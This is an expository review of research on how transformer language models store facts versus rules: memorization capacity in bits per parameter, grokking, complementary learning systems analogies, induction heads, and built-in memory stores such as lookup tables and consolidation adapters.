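In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest transformer that could learn a set of made-up associations, each linking a subject and a relation to an object. In some sets the relations were symmetric, like "sibling of", so about half of the associations followed from the others. With careful tuning of the training settings, these sets needed smaller networks than random sets did, at least from 360 associations upward. When the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the symmetric sets needed networks just as large as the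 random ones. Those networks had apparently stored each association as a separate fact, even though about half could be derived from the rest.

### How many bits a weight can hold

Information theory offers a way to measure how much a network has to store. It takes *k* bits to specify one of 2^*k* equally likely options. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, gives the example of a university's founding year. If about 500 years are equally likely, specifying the right one takes about 9 bits, however good the network's design. In long multiplication, by contrast, a short procedure produces an unlimited number of answers.

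Li looked for this difference by testing real models on 1,400 questions, many about obscure facts. Among open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, scores rose steadily with the logarithm of size. But after allowing for size, scores rose by only 0.13 percentage points a month with newer models, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If factual recall had improved as quickly as general benchmark performance, the gain would have been about 1.29 points a month. Newer training methods therefore seem to fit more skill into each weight but not more facts. The choice of questions favors this result somewhat, because Li dropped any that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong.

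To measure what a particular model has stored, researchers can compare its predictions with random guessing. If there are *V* equally likely tokens and the model gives the correct one a probability of *p*, then:

bits stored = log₂ *V* + log₂ *p*

If 2,048 possible tokens are equally likely, there are 11 bits of uncertainty about which one is right. If a model gives the right token a probability of 0.5, only 1 bit remains, so the model has stored the other 10.

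*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to models with up to 20 million parameters, trained on sequences of 64 random tokens that offered nothing to generalize from. As the researchers added sequences, the number of stored bits rose and then leveled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters reached about 25 million bits, the equivalent of 36,000 complete sequences. Across models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers for the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision wasn't used for storage.

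Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier estimated that models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. In their made-up biographies, a person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun together contain 47.6 bits. Models reached 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact about 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times.

The gap probably exists mainly because the two experiments counted different things. Morris and colleagues counted all the information in random strings. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the names and attributes, although their models also had to learn English sentences and how to get from a name to the right details. Morris and colleagues also trained for longer, with a million updates of 2,048 sequences each, so a model learning 36,000 sequences would have seen each more than 50,000 times.

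These differences may not explain everything. Basareh and colleagues used associations with no sentences to learn and showed each one up to 40,000 times, but measured only 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on their larger sets. However, they required perfect recall of every association, whereas the formula above gives credit for partial knowledge. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) reports a much lower figure, about 0.785 bits per parameter, for small transformers that learned random labels for short inputs. Capacity varies among transformers, so 2 bits per parameter is a better guide than 3.6 for facts that a model learns from ordinary text.

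At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes. A founding year would use the capacity of four or five weights, but it needn't be stored in any particular four or five, or in an MLP layer. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with no MLP layers and still got close to 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures. Attention can therefore store facts when there are no MLP layers, although Peng and colleagues' retraining tests suggested that it mostly provides access to facts when MLP layers are present.

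### Trying the definitions on hard cases

Which city is a country's capital is a partly predictable fact. Suppose the largest city is the capital in three quarters of countries. If a model already knows which city is largest, storing that a country follows the pattern takes only about 0.4 bits (−log₂ 0.75). Storing that Australia is an exception takes 2 bits, plus the bits needed to pick out Canberra from Australia's other cities.

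The English past tense also combines a pattern with exceptions. A model can learn to add "-ed" and apply it to verbs it has never seen, but it has to store "went". Google DeepMind researchers call this kind of task "memorisation with rules of thumb" and give the plural of "child" as another example. Storing exceptions may also protect the rule. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* suggests that a network could get worse at ordinary birds, much as the network in McClelland and colleagues' simulation did, if the same pattern had to cover penguins.

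A model that has memorized a quotation has stored its wording. Much of any quotation is predictable from ordinary English, so Morris and colleagues measure memorization only by how much better the model predicts a passage than a reference model trained on far more text. By this measure, a model that writes "cat" a thousand times on request needn't have memorized anything. The name of the person who said the quotation is a separate fact, and a model could store either the name or the wording without the other.

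Following a laboratory protocol takes both facts and skills. In the standard procedure for copying DNA, the supplier's recommended running time for a particular enzyme is a fact. Estimating the right temperature for a new pair of primers, the short strands that start the copying, is a skill, and so is working out why a run failed. A model might also recite the whole protocol without being able to adapt it. A correct answer to one question about the protocol doesn't show whether the model knows the facts, has the skills, or has only memorized the text.

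The equation 7 × 8 = 56 follows from the rules of arithmetic, so it isn't a fact in the sense above. Children memorize it anyway, and a language model may do the same. Experiments that remove some of a model's weights suggest that arithmetic can behave like recall. The answer is 56 whether the model recalls it or calculates it, so to tell which it did, researchers have to test the model on new problems or look at how it gets the answer.

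### A table or a rule for the same sums

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 gives 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do this with the numbers 0 to 112, with 0 coming after 112, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Storing the answers to the training pairs in a table would take about 26,000 bits, and storing the answers to all the pairs would take about 87,000.

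The network quickly got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it hadn't seen. Its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

When Nanda and colleagues examined the trained network, they found that it was adding angles. It places each number *a* on a circle at an angle of 2π*ka*/113, where *k* is a fixed whole number. It then combines the two numbers' sines and cosines using standard identities such as:

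cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

This gives the angle for *a* + *b*. Sums above 112 go around the circle again, as modular addition requires. The network then scores each possible answer *c* by cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which is highest when *c* is correct. For any one *k*, some wrong answers score almost as high, so the network adds up the scores for five values of *k*, and only the right answer does best on all five.

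Deleting those five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while deleting the other 95% slightly improved it. By making such deletions at different points in training, Nanda and colleagues found that the rule had started to form while the network still relied on memorized answers. Accuracy jumped later, as weight decay, a training penalty that keeps shrinking the weights, removed the memorized answers. So for part of its training the network held both a table and a rule, and its answers to the training pairs did not reveal the change. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar sequence in a simpler two-layer network, with memorization followed by two stages of generalization.

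In experiments by Morris and colleagues, language models memorized text until they reached capacity and then began to generalize. But Song and Ye trained small transformers on modular division and found that some generalized immediately, even though they had enough estimated capacity to memorize the training answers. They propose that whether a network memorizes or generalizes depends on which solution it learns faster.

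To estimate how fast networks memorize, Song and Ye trained networks of the same sizes on random labels containing as much information as the division answers. Their fitted curve implies that memorizing takes about 37 passes through the data when the labels fill a tenth of a network's capacity, and about 3,100 when they fill half. Larger networks therefore memorize a given dataset sooner, which makes them more likely to do so before they learn the rule. The size at which grokking began tracked the size at which memorization became faster than learning the rule, although the two didn't match exactly.

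### Learning a rule and its exceptions together

Modular addition has no exceptions, so a network that has learned the rule can discard the table. With English verbs, it has to keep both "-ed" and "went". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, reduce this problem to a form simple enough to solve mathematically. Each training example is a list of *d* random numbers with a label of +1 or −1. With probability 1 − *ε*, the label follows a hidden rule:

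label = sign(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*_*d* *x*_*d*)

Each label is set by a coin toss with probability *ε* and otherwise follows a rule. A model can only memorize the random labels, and they aren't marked in the training data. Farné and colleagues measure how often the model gets new examples of the rule wrong and how often it fails to recall the random labels.

A linear model, which can only compute a weighted sum of the inputs, can't do well at both learning the hidden rule and memorizing the labels set by coin toss. If it found the rule exactly, it would get about half of the coin-toss labels wrong, and changing its weights to fit them would pull it away from the rule. A model that first expands the inputs into very many features can do better. The part of this expansion that varies linearly with the inputs helps it learn the rule, while the nonlinear part lets it pick out individual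 examples and store their labels.

If the linear part is too strong, the settings that give the best performance on new examples also make the model forget some of the facts, while too strong a nonlinear part lets the model remember every fact but learn the rule less well. For models trained to minimize squared error, Farné and colleagues found an exact balance between the two parts that avoids this trade-off. In one case, a tenth of the labels were set by coin toss, and there were twice as many rule-following examples as numbers in each input. The balanced model recalled all the facts and got 20.8% of new examples wrong, compared with 20.1% for the best possible learner of the rule.

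The gap widens with much more data. A hundred times as many examples would eventually cut the balanced model's error on the rule by a factor of 10, but would cut the best possible learner's error by a factor of 100. It is not yet known whether any network can learn the rule at the faster rate and still recall the facts.

The researchers also tried the task with photographs, training networks to tell cats from dogs while memorizing random "cat" or "dog" labels for 1,228 automobiles. With fixed random features, the network got many of the automobile labels wrong at the settings that worked best for new cats and dogs. A four-layer network that learned its own features reproduced every automobile label at its best settings. This test may be easier than learning irregular verbs, because automobiles look nothing like cats or dogs, while "go" looks like a regular verb.

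A single network can therefore hold a rule and arbitrary facts without a separate module for each. This doesn't contradict complementary learning systems theory, because these networks train on all their examples together and so avoid the catastrophic interference that the theory's two systems are meant to prevent. Farné and colleagues leave open whether larger networks still store the two separately, for instance by keeping facts mainly in MLP layers or mainly in attention.

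## What the theory predicts about transformers

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly based their theory on brains and small networks, long before large language models existed. To apply it to a transformer, researchers have to decide which part, if any, does the job of the hippocampus and which does the job of the neocortex. They disagree, and McClelland has co-written papers that support different answers.

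### The context window as hippocampus

Chan, Santoro and colleagues, including McClelland, suggested in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) that the weights correspond to the neocortex and the context window to the hippocampus. Pretraining changes the weights gradually, as the theory says experience changes the neocortex, while the model can use what is in its context window immediately. *Memory, Consciousness and Large Language Model* (2024) draws the same correspondence. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) adds a counterpart for consolidation, in which fine-tuning on earlier experiences moves them into the weights, much as replay trains the neocortex.

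The hippocampus stores memories by changing connections, whereas a context window holds information in temporary activations. Chan and colleagues reply that both can support the same computation. Their argument relies on the modern Hopfield network, a model of memory that stores patterns and recovers a whole one from a part, as CA3 does in the hippocampus. One step of recovery is:

new state = *s*₁*x*₁ + *s*₂*x*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*x*ₙ

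Here *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the stored patterns. The shares *s*₁ to *s*ₙ add up to 1, and the patterns most like the current state get the largest shares. An attention head does nearly the same thing when it compares a query with the keys and adds up the values. McClelland also uses this network to connect brains with transformers in *Complementary Learning Systems in Brains and Machines*, the abstract of a 2026 ICLR talk. He writes that today's AI systems have complementary learning systems "in a sense".

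But unlike the hippocampus, a context window doesn't keep a memory after the experience ends. McClelland had made this objection himself in an earlier paper, *Extending Machine Language Models toward Human-Level Language Understanding* (McClelland, Hill and colleagues, 2019). It noted that the language model GPT-3 could correctly use a word it had just seen for the first time, but lost the word once the context was gone, as a patient without a medial temporal lobe would. The paper proposed giving models an external memory that would store a compressed record of each situation for attention to search later.

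### The context window as working memory

If the context window works only while the text is in front of the model, it may be closer to working memory than to the hippocampus. *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2024) compares it to the prefrontal cortex, which keeps information active until something replaces it. Part of the evidence comes from changing the order of examples. Two language models were given the grid positions of nine colored animals, where the color determined one coordinate and the animal the other, and were asked about the 16 remaining combinations. Like people, the models did better when related examples were grouped together than when the examples were shuffled. A network that learned the same task through its weights did better with shuffled examples. Working out a rule from a few examples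 is also closer to what researchers attribute to the prefrontal cortex than to the role the original theory gives the hippocampus, which is to keep experiences separate.

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, also treat the context window as working memory. They compare episodic memory to an external store, such as a database that a program searches for notes to copy back into the context. The weights hold semantic memory. Leibo and colleagues come close to this view when they describe their model in more detail, matching its stored memories to the hippocampus and the contents of its prompt to activity across the cortex.

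Such a system still lacks consolidation unless someone trains the model on its notes. Xu and colleagues calculate how many notes the model could need without that training on tasks that combine familiar concepts in new ways. With 100 concepts, there are 4,950 pairs. Suppose the model always answers correctly for pairs in its notes but gets at most half of the others right. To reach 90% overall, it needs notes on at least 3,960 pairs, whereas a learner that finds the underlying rule may need far fewer. The gap disappears if the model can work out the rule from the notes in its context, which capable models often can.

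### A fact store inside the weights

Another proposal places both systems inside the weights, with facts in the MLP layers and skills mainly in attention. Xu and colleagues cite several findings in its favor. Geva and colleagues described MLP layers as memories that match a pattern and return associated content, and Meng and colleagues traced facts to particular MLP layers. Yao and colleagues reported that ordinary fine-tuning changes how attention reaches facts but not the MLP units that hold them. A layer whose units each respond to a few specific patterns also resembles the hippocampus, which uses sparse codes.

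However, the theory mainly requires a hippocampus to learn fast, and the MLP layers don't. Gradient descent trains them alongside attention, on the same examples and usually at the same learning rate. A fact store in the MLP layers would therefore be a specialized region of the slow learner.

The neocortex has specialized regions too. McClelland, Hill and their co-authors estimate that it has around 100 well-defined anatomical subdivisions. Damage near the front of the temporal lobe impairs people's knowledge of objects, including their names and how to hold them. Damage to parts of the frontal and parietal lobes can severely impair grammar and reasoning about relations while leaving the understanding of concrete nouns largely intact. If damage to MLP layers mostly affected facts and damage to attention mostly affected skills, the model would be more like these patients than like HM.

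### Language models as implicit memory

Park (2026), in *Position*, rejects all of these mappings and argues that language models resemble implicit memory, which supports habits and practiced skills and depends largely on the basal ganglia and other regions below the cortex. Models learn gradually and from their errors, spread information across many units, and respond automatically to a prompt. On this view, they have no true counterpart of the hippocampus or of semantic memory in the neocortex.

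But most of these similarities apply to the neocortex as well as the basal ganglia. In complementary learning systems theory, the neocortex also learns gradually and uses overlapping codes, and the simulated neocortex learns from errors. McClelland and colleagues suspected in 1995 that the same principles apply to some of the brain's systems for learning skills. Park also points out that fine-tuning can damage a model's earlier knowledge, whereas the neocortex is stable. The theory, however, attributes that stability to slow, interleaved learning, and predicts similar damage if the neocortex had to learn new material quickly by itself.

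Park's better evidence is that models trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that require "B is A", whereas semantic memory should let people use a relation in either direction. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025), another paper co-written by McClelland, explains this failure differently. It suggests that learning in weights is tied to the form in which the material appeared, and that episodic memory helps by bringing back the original experience. A small transformer trained on one direction of a relation scored close to zero on the reverse, but did very well when the researchers put the relevant training example back into its context. So the failure could also come from a neocortex-like learner without a hippocampus.

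Park's position is hard to test by looking for tasks that models can't do. In one of Park's examples, ChatGPT-5 added up 108 ones and got 120. Park accepts that fixing such errors wouldn't show that a model has explicit memory, since developers could have trained it on similar problems. Park therefore suggests training a model without any multiplication problems, teaching it addition and the definition of multiplication, and seeing whether it can multiply.

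| | Weights | Context window | External store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Neocortex | Hippocampus | Not discussed |
| Leibo and colleagues | Neocortex | Hippocampus and activity across the cortex | Hippocampus |
| Russin and colleagues | Slow, incremental learning | Prefrontal working memory | Not discussed |
| Xu and colleagues | Semantic memory | Working memory | Episodic memory |
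| Park | Implicit memory | Working memory | Useful, but no substitute for a hippocampus |

All five treat the weights as a single slow learner, but they disagree about which part of the brain it resembles. The predictions below assume only that the weights are a single slow learner and that some store outside them takes in new information quickly.

### Why pretraining doesn't need two stores

According to the theory, the brain needs two systems because an animal meets things one after another, can't arrange to meet them again in a better order, and may have to act on a single experience soon afterwards. One network couldn't learn that fast without catastrophic interference.

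Pretraining avoids this problem because developers collect the text in advance and can shuffle it. In the Instella-MoE run, a passage about penguins would have shared its update with thousands of others. The model also doesn't have to use a fact as soon as it appears, because nobody relies on it until training ends. The neocortex-like learner therefore gets, from the start, the mix of examples that the brain needs a hippocampus to provide.

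The theory therefore gives no reason to expect a separate fact store inside the weights, though it doesn't rule one out. If researchers find one, they will need another explanation. The transformer's design might explain it, since attention has to move information between positions while the MLP layers contain most of the weights. Arbitrary facts might also be stored separately because they have little in common for a network to exploit.

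Lampinen and colleagues' argument doesn't change this conclusion. Their reason for having two systems would still apply even if the training data were perfectly mixed, since it concerns using old experiences in new ways. But that requires a record of whole experiences that the model can read back into its context, which a set of MLP units that returns "Paris" for "France" wouldn't provide.

Real training is also less evenly mixed than this argument assumes. Developers usually follow pretraining with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, each on different material. Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that this sequence wouldn't work if large models suffered severe interference, and attributes much of their resistance to their size and pretraining. Even within pretraining, a fact that appears 100 times in 420,000 updates comes up only about once every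 4,200 updates, and everything the model learns in between could erode it. That might favor storing rare facts where other learning is less likely to disturb them, but it doesn't require a second, faster learner.

### Five predictions

The ideas behind predictions 1, 2, 3 and 5 were developed for brains and small networks. Applying them to large language models, and saying what would refute them there, takes further inference. Prediction 4 goes beyond the theory.

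**1. Fast learning of new material in shared weights overwrites old material unless training mixes in old examples.** This extends the penguin simulation to fine-tuning. Researchers could teach one copy of a model new facts alone and another copy the same facts mixed with old examples. Once both copies knew the new facts equally well, they would stop training and compare what each had lost. The prediction would be wrong if the copy that saw only new facts lost no more than the other. A lower score on old material doesn't prove that training overwrote it. Infinite Faculty describes studies in which interference was strongest near the output, so retraining the output layers recovered earlier tasks fairly easily. Interference also tends to be weaker in larger models, so the test should cover several sizes.

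**2. A separate fast store can hold new specifics without that damage.** This is partly true of the context window by design, since reading a document doesn't change the weights. The prediction would still be wrong if new facts in the context disrupted unrelated answers as much as fine-tuning on them would, or if the model could hold only a few new facts before mixing them up. Park gives a possible example of disruption. After being given a hypothesis about the Earth's rotation reversing, ChatGPT-5 answered that the sun rises in the west. But the model may just have been answering as if the hypothesis were true, so a good test would use material unrelated to the question.

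**3. Slow, mixed training lets facts and skills share one network.** Kumaran and colleagues propose that the kind of network that learned regular words along with exceptions like "pint" also underlies abilities as varied as perception, factual knowledge and skilled action. Researchers could test this by comparing one transformer trained on both facts and skills with two smaller transformers of the same combined size, one trained on facts and the other on skills. If the separate networks consistently did much better, the prediction would be wrong. All three networks would need plenty of spare capacity, because a network nearly full of facts has little room for skills however its weights are arranged. Finding most facts in the MLP layers wouldn't refute the prediction, because facts and skills can share a network without sharing every weight.

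**4. Arbitrary and rare facts rely on narrowly used weights, and common ones on widely shared weights.** This extrapolates from the theory, which places pattern separation in the hippocampus and so doesn't predict that a slow learner should keep rare facts apart. The reason to expect it in a transformer is that training constantly adjusts the weights that many examples use. A rare fact stored in those weights might be lost before it next appears, whereas a common one would be reinforced often. Infinite Faculty reports that in wider networks, different tasks require sparser changes that overlap less, so some separation could arise without a dedicated store.

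The prediction would be wrong if deleting narrowly used weights did no more harm to rare facts than to common facts and general skills. That result would count against the extrapolation but not the theory. Researchers should also vary rarity and arbitrariness separately, because some arbitrary facts are common, such as the capital of France, and some rare facts are easy to work out, such as the sum of two particular nine-digit numbers.

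**5. Material that fits existing knowledge is learned faster and disrupts that knowledge less.** Kumaran and colleagues added this to the theory after the experiments on rats in a familiar arena. To test it in a language model, researchers could prepare two sets of new facts, one that fits what the model has already learned and one that conflicts with it, and present both equally often at the same learning rate. The prediction would be wrong if the fitting facts took as long to learn as the conflicting ones or disrupted old knowledge as much. A model trained on facts about a new species of bird may answer that it can fly only because earlier training covered other birds, which could be mistaken for new learning. Researchers should therefore test the model before and after training, using details it couldn't have inferred from earlier training.

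## The context window and built-in lookup tables as separate stores

In complementary learning systems theory, the hippocampus has to be a separate store because it learns fast. In artificial neural networks, a separate store doesn't have to be fast. The context window is both fast and separate, but engineers have also built separate lookup tables into networks, and pretraining fills those as slowly as it trains the rest of the network.

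| Store | How it takes in new material | Separate from the shared weights? | Does the material last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | From one experience | Yes | Days to years |
| Context window | As soon as the model reads it | Yes | Only while the text is there |
| Built-in lookup table | Usually through slow training | Yes | Yes |
| External database | As soon as someone adds an entry | Yes | Yes |

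If separation is what protects old knowledge, a slowly trained table should protect it too.

### How a model copies from its context

Suppose a document mentions a made-up person called Miriam Quill and uses the first name again a page later. After the second "Miriam", a model can predict "Quill", even if that name never appeared in its training data. Taking each name as one token, two attention heads in different layers are enough:

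1. At "Quill", a head in an early layer attends to the position just before it. It adds to the running vector at "Quill" the information that the previous token was "Miriam".
2. At the second "Miriam", a head in a later layer forms a query that matches any position whose previous token was "Miriam". The key at "Quill" now fits.
3. The later head's value and output weights copy "Quill" into the running vector at the second "Miriam", which raises the score of "Quill" as the next token.

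Elhage and colleagues call the later head an induction head. They found induction heads in transformers with two attention layers but not in those with one, because the early head has to label "Quill" before another head can search for the label. Induction heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, so they don't depend on which words usually go together.

The link between "Miriam" and "Quill" exists only in the activations. Gradient descent takes many updates to produce the two heads, but once they exist, they can copy almost any pair after it appears once.

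### Attention as memory retrieval

The induction head's search closely resembles retrieval from a modern Hopfield network, which adds up its stored patterns in shares that depend on how well each one matches. The share of each pattern *x*ᵢ, given the current state *q*, is:

share of *x*ᵢ = e^(*β* *x*ᵢ·*q*) ÷ (sum of e^(*β* *x*ⱼ·*q*) over all stored patterns)

The product *x*ᵢ·*q* measures similarity, and *β* controls how large a share the best match gets. If two stored patterns have similarities of 5 and 1, their shares are 98% and 2% when *β* is 1, so the network retrieves the first pattern almost unchanged. When *β* is 0.1, the shares are 60% and 40%, and the network retrieves a blend of the two patterns.

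An attention head computes its shares with the same formula, using keys as the patterns and setting *β* to 1 divided by the square root of the number of dimensions in a key. Unlike the Hopfield network, which returns the stored pattern itself, an attention head finds a position by its key and returns that position's value. In the example, the key carries "comes after Miriam" and the value carries "Quill".

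Ordinary weights can act as a memory of this general kind, but one with more interference. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) goes through the argument for a single linear layer. Each step of gradient descent adds a term to the weights that combines the training input *x*ₙ with an error signal *e*ₙ. After *N* steps, the layer's response to a new input *x* is:

output = *xW*₀ + (*x*·*x*₁)*e*₁ + (*x*·*x*₂)*e*₂ + … + (*x*·*x*_*N*)*e*_*N*

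Here *W*₀ denotes the starting weights. Every past input contributes in proportion to its similarity to the new one, and there is no exponential to make the best match dominate, so training on penguins can spoil the answers about robins. Each training input's contribution remains in the weights, but it may become inaccessible. The weights contain only the sum of these contributions, which may be impossible to separate again.

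### Which data favor learning from context

Whether a network uses its context or its weights depends partly on its training data. In 2022, Chan and colleagues showed small transformers eight labeled handwritten characters, then a ninth to label. A network could store each character's label in its weights, or it could find the same character earlier in the sequence and copy its label. The researchers tested copying with unfamiliar characters whose labels changed from sequence to sequence, and recall from the weights with familiar characters that were missing from the first eight.

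Networks learned to use the context when characters came in bursts, so that the one in question had often just appeared. They also did so when there were many kinds of character, most of them rare, which gave the network few chances to store each one in its weights. Networks relied more on their weights when there were few kinds of character and the data was evenly spread. A single network did both when a few characters were very common and most were rare, as words are in natural language.

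A network can lose its ability to use the context as training continues. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks for much longer, on data where copying a label from the context and recalling it from the weights both gave the right answer. The networks first learned to copy and later switched to recall, while their training loss kept falling. Once the weights supply the answer, maintaining the copying heads does little to reduce the loss, and the two methods seem to compete for the same capacity. A penalty on large weights helped preserve copying, perhaps because one copying mechanism works for every character, while stored labels need weights for each. Language models trained on trillions of tokens still learn readily from context, probably because text keeps introducing names and details that no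 earlier passage contained.

### What the original text provides

A model can use a saved passage to answer questions that training on the passage didn't prepare its weights for, such as the reversed relations that Lampinen and colleagues tested. They explain this through latent learning, which means learning something that doesn't help with the present task but may help later. Psychologists first described it in rats that explored a maze without reward and later found food there quickly. Similarly, the reverse of "A is B" doesn't help predict the training text, but someone may ask for it later.

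Lampinen and colleagues supplied the relevant past example themselves, so the gains show what a perfect retrieval system could offer. How well a network learned to use retrieved examples also depended on whether its earlier training sequences had included cases where one part helped with another.

*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) found a similar contrast in language models that learned facts of the form "X is the mother of Y". After simple fine-tuning, the models got 1% of the reversed questions right, though learning from context could solve the task. But models that first memorized the facts by rote could then learn to reverse them, including facts whose reversal they hadn't practiced. So models can recall facts from their weights in reverse if they are trained to do so.

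Putting a fact in the context doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) compared 31 models on questions where the context contradicted what they had memorized. Larger models tended to give the memorized answer, as did models asked about well-known subjects, but model families differed widely. Rewording the question or adding unrelated prose also affected which answer models gave. The effect of unrelated prose is some evidence against the prediction that a separate store leaves everything else unchanged. Irrelevant text doesn't alter the weights, but it can affect whether the model answers from them.

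### Moving context into the weights

Consolidation would let a model keep what it read after the text leaves the context window. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, based their design partly on complementary learning systems theory. The model reads a text and writes questions that someone might later ask about it. A frozen copy answers them with the text in its context, and a second copy learns to give the same answers without the text. Training changes only newly added weights in the MLP layers and mixes in general questions to protect existing abilities, much as interleaved learning does.

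The researchers score the result with two ratios:

consolidation rate = (score after training − original score) ÷ (score with the text − original score)

retention rate = score on other material after training ÷ original score on that material

If a model got 20% of questions right without the text, 90% with it and 80% after training, the consolidation rate would be 60/70, or 86%. After 50 factual edits in a row on a 14-billion-parameter model, Cortex reached a consolidation rate of 88.9% and a retention rate of 99.8%. AlphaEdit, which edits weights directly, reached 22.7% and 96.0%. Training the attention weights as well lowered both of Cortex's scores.

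Cortex writes to the weights through gradient descent, but a second network can also generate the weight changes. In *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs*, Suri and Manocha (2026) trained such a network to read conversations and output an adapter, a small set of changes to the main model's weights, in one pass with no further training. The main model then answers with the adapter attached and can also search a store of the original conversations. This makes writing to the weights fast, although the second network first needed long training on about 900,000 synthetic examples.

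Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, answered 21.9% of questions about long conversations correctly with the adapter alone, 40.6% with the text store alone, and 47.7% with both. Across three models, the adapter added 12 to 15 points when the text search missed the relevant passage, and 4 to 5 points even when the researchers supplied it. The adapter seemed to reduce accuracy on facts that had changed during the conversations. Adding it to the text store lowered Gemma's score on those questions from 62.1% to 51.7%, though there were only about 30 of them, so the difference is three answers.

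Facts often lose detail on the way into the weights. *Self-Keyed In-Parameter Memorization for External Memory-Free Dialogue Recall in Frozen Language Models* (2026) wrote 32 facts from a dialogue into the weights of five models. The models recalled 81.1% of answers that were proper nouns but only 36.9% of descriptive ones, such as "a lighter shade of gray". The main limit appeared to be how well the models extracted the facts from the dialogue before storing them.

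### Building a lookup table into the network

A memory layer searches keys and values much as an attention head does. Its keys and values are trained weights, whereas the model computes an attention head's from the current text, so a memory layer's contents persist from one text to the next. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) made very large stores practical with a fast way to find the best-matching keys. Each input reads and updates only a few slots, and a 12-layer transformer with one such layer did better than an ordinary 24-layer one. *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024) extended the approach to several million key-value pairs.

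The Chinese company DeepSeek uses a simpler address. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe its Engram module, which looks up short phrases directly:

1. At each position, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three, ignoring differences such as capital letters.
2. A fixed formula, called a hash, converts each group into row numbers in several tables. Two phrases may land on the same row in one table but are unlikely to do so in all of them.
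3. Engram joins the rows into one vector and compares it with the running vector, which contains information from the wider context. The result is a gate between 0 and 1.
4. The gate scales the retrieved information before Engram adds it to the running vector. If the phrase doesn't fit the context, the gate is close to 0.

This resembles Kumaran and colleagues' example of pattern separation, which uses units for pairs and triples of inputs. If each word is a token, "Alexander the Great" and "Peter the Great" share the two-word row for "the Great" but have different three-word rows.

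The table, unlike the hippocampus, learns along with the rest of the network. In a 27-billion-parameter model, gradient descent trained the table's 5.7 billion weights over 262 billion tokens, at five times the learning rate of the other weights. Released models already use this design. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a similar table, and *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash among the models that use one.

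In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025), Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple organized the store by topic. They sorted training documents into 16 clusters, split each into 16 more, and so on for four levels. Each cluster has its own block of MLP weights, which the model adds when it processes a document on that topic. A second-level block trains on about one document in 256, all on related subjects, so unrelated text can't overwrite it.

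The benefit was largest for rare facts. When asked for the atomic numbers of the elements that appear least often in the training data, a 1.4-billion-parameter model got 17% right without the blocks and 83% with them. This fits the idea that models gradually lose rare facts stored in weights that training constantly adjusts for other purposes.

### Switching the store off

If a separate store holds the facts, turning it off should damage recall and spare other abilities. With Engram's table off, the model kept 29 to 44% of its original scores on tests of factual knowledge, compared with 81 to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the supplied text. Removing some of a model's ordinary weights can also preserve its ability to answer such open-book questions.

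The other layers were trained with the table in place, so removing it also takes away input they rely on. This makes results on complex tasks hard to interpret, so Cheng and colleagues focused on facts and reading. Their test therefore shows little about how heavily reasoning depends on the table.

Other stores also held many of the facts, but not all. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) found that turning off a small model's separate memory cut recall from 99.8% to 33%, averaged over five training runs. Training had apparently left a minority of the facts in the main network. In a 410-million-parameter model with Apple's memory bank, blocking the best-matching sixteenth of the bank cut accuracy on atomic numbers from 70% to 20%.

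A more thorough approach is to train a model to look facts up outside the network. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) did this with a database of facts that the model queried in words. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the written queries with vectors. Its training data mark each factual phrase, and the loss skips the words inside it, so training doesn't directly reward memorizing them. The model learns to output a marker where a fact belongs. The model's running vector at the marker is the query, and the program inserts the best-matching text into the context.

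With 360 million parameters, the model scored as follows on four tests of factual knowledge:

| Test | Standard model | Lookup on | Lookup off |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| PopQA (including obscure subjects) | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| T-REx (completing factual statements) | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| FActScore (accuracy of written biographies) | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |

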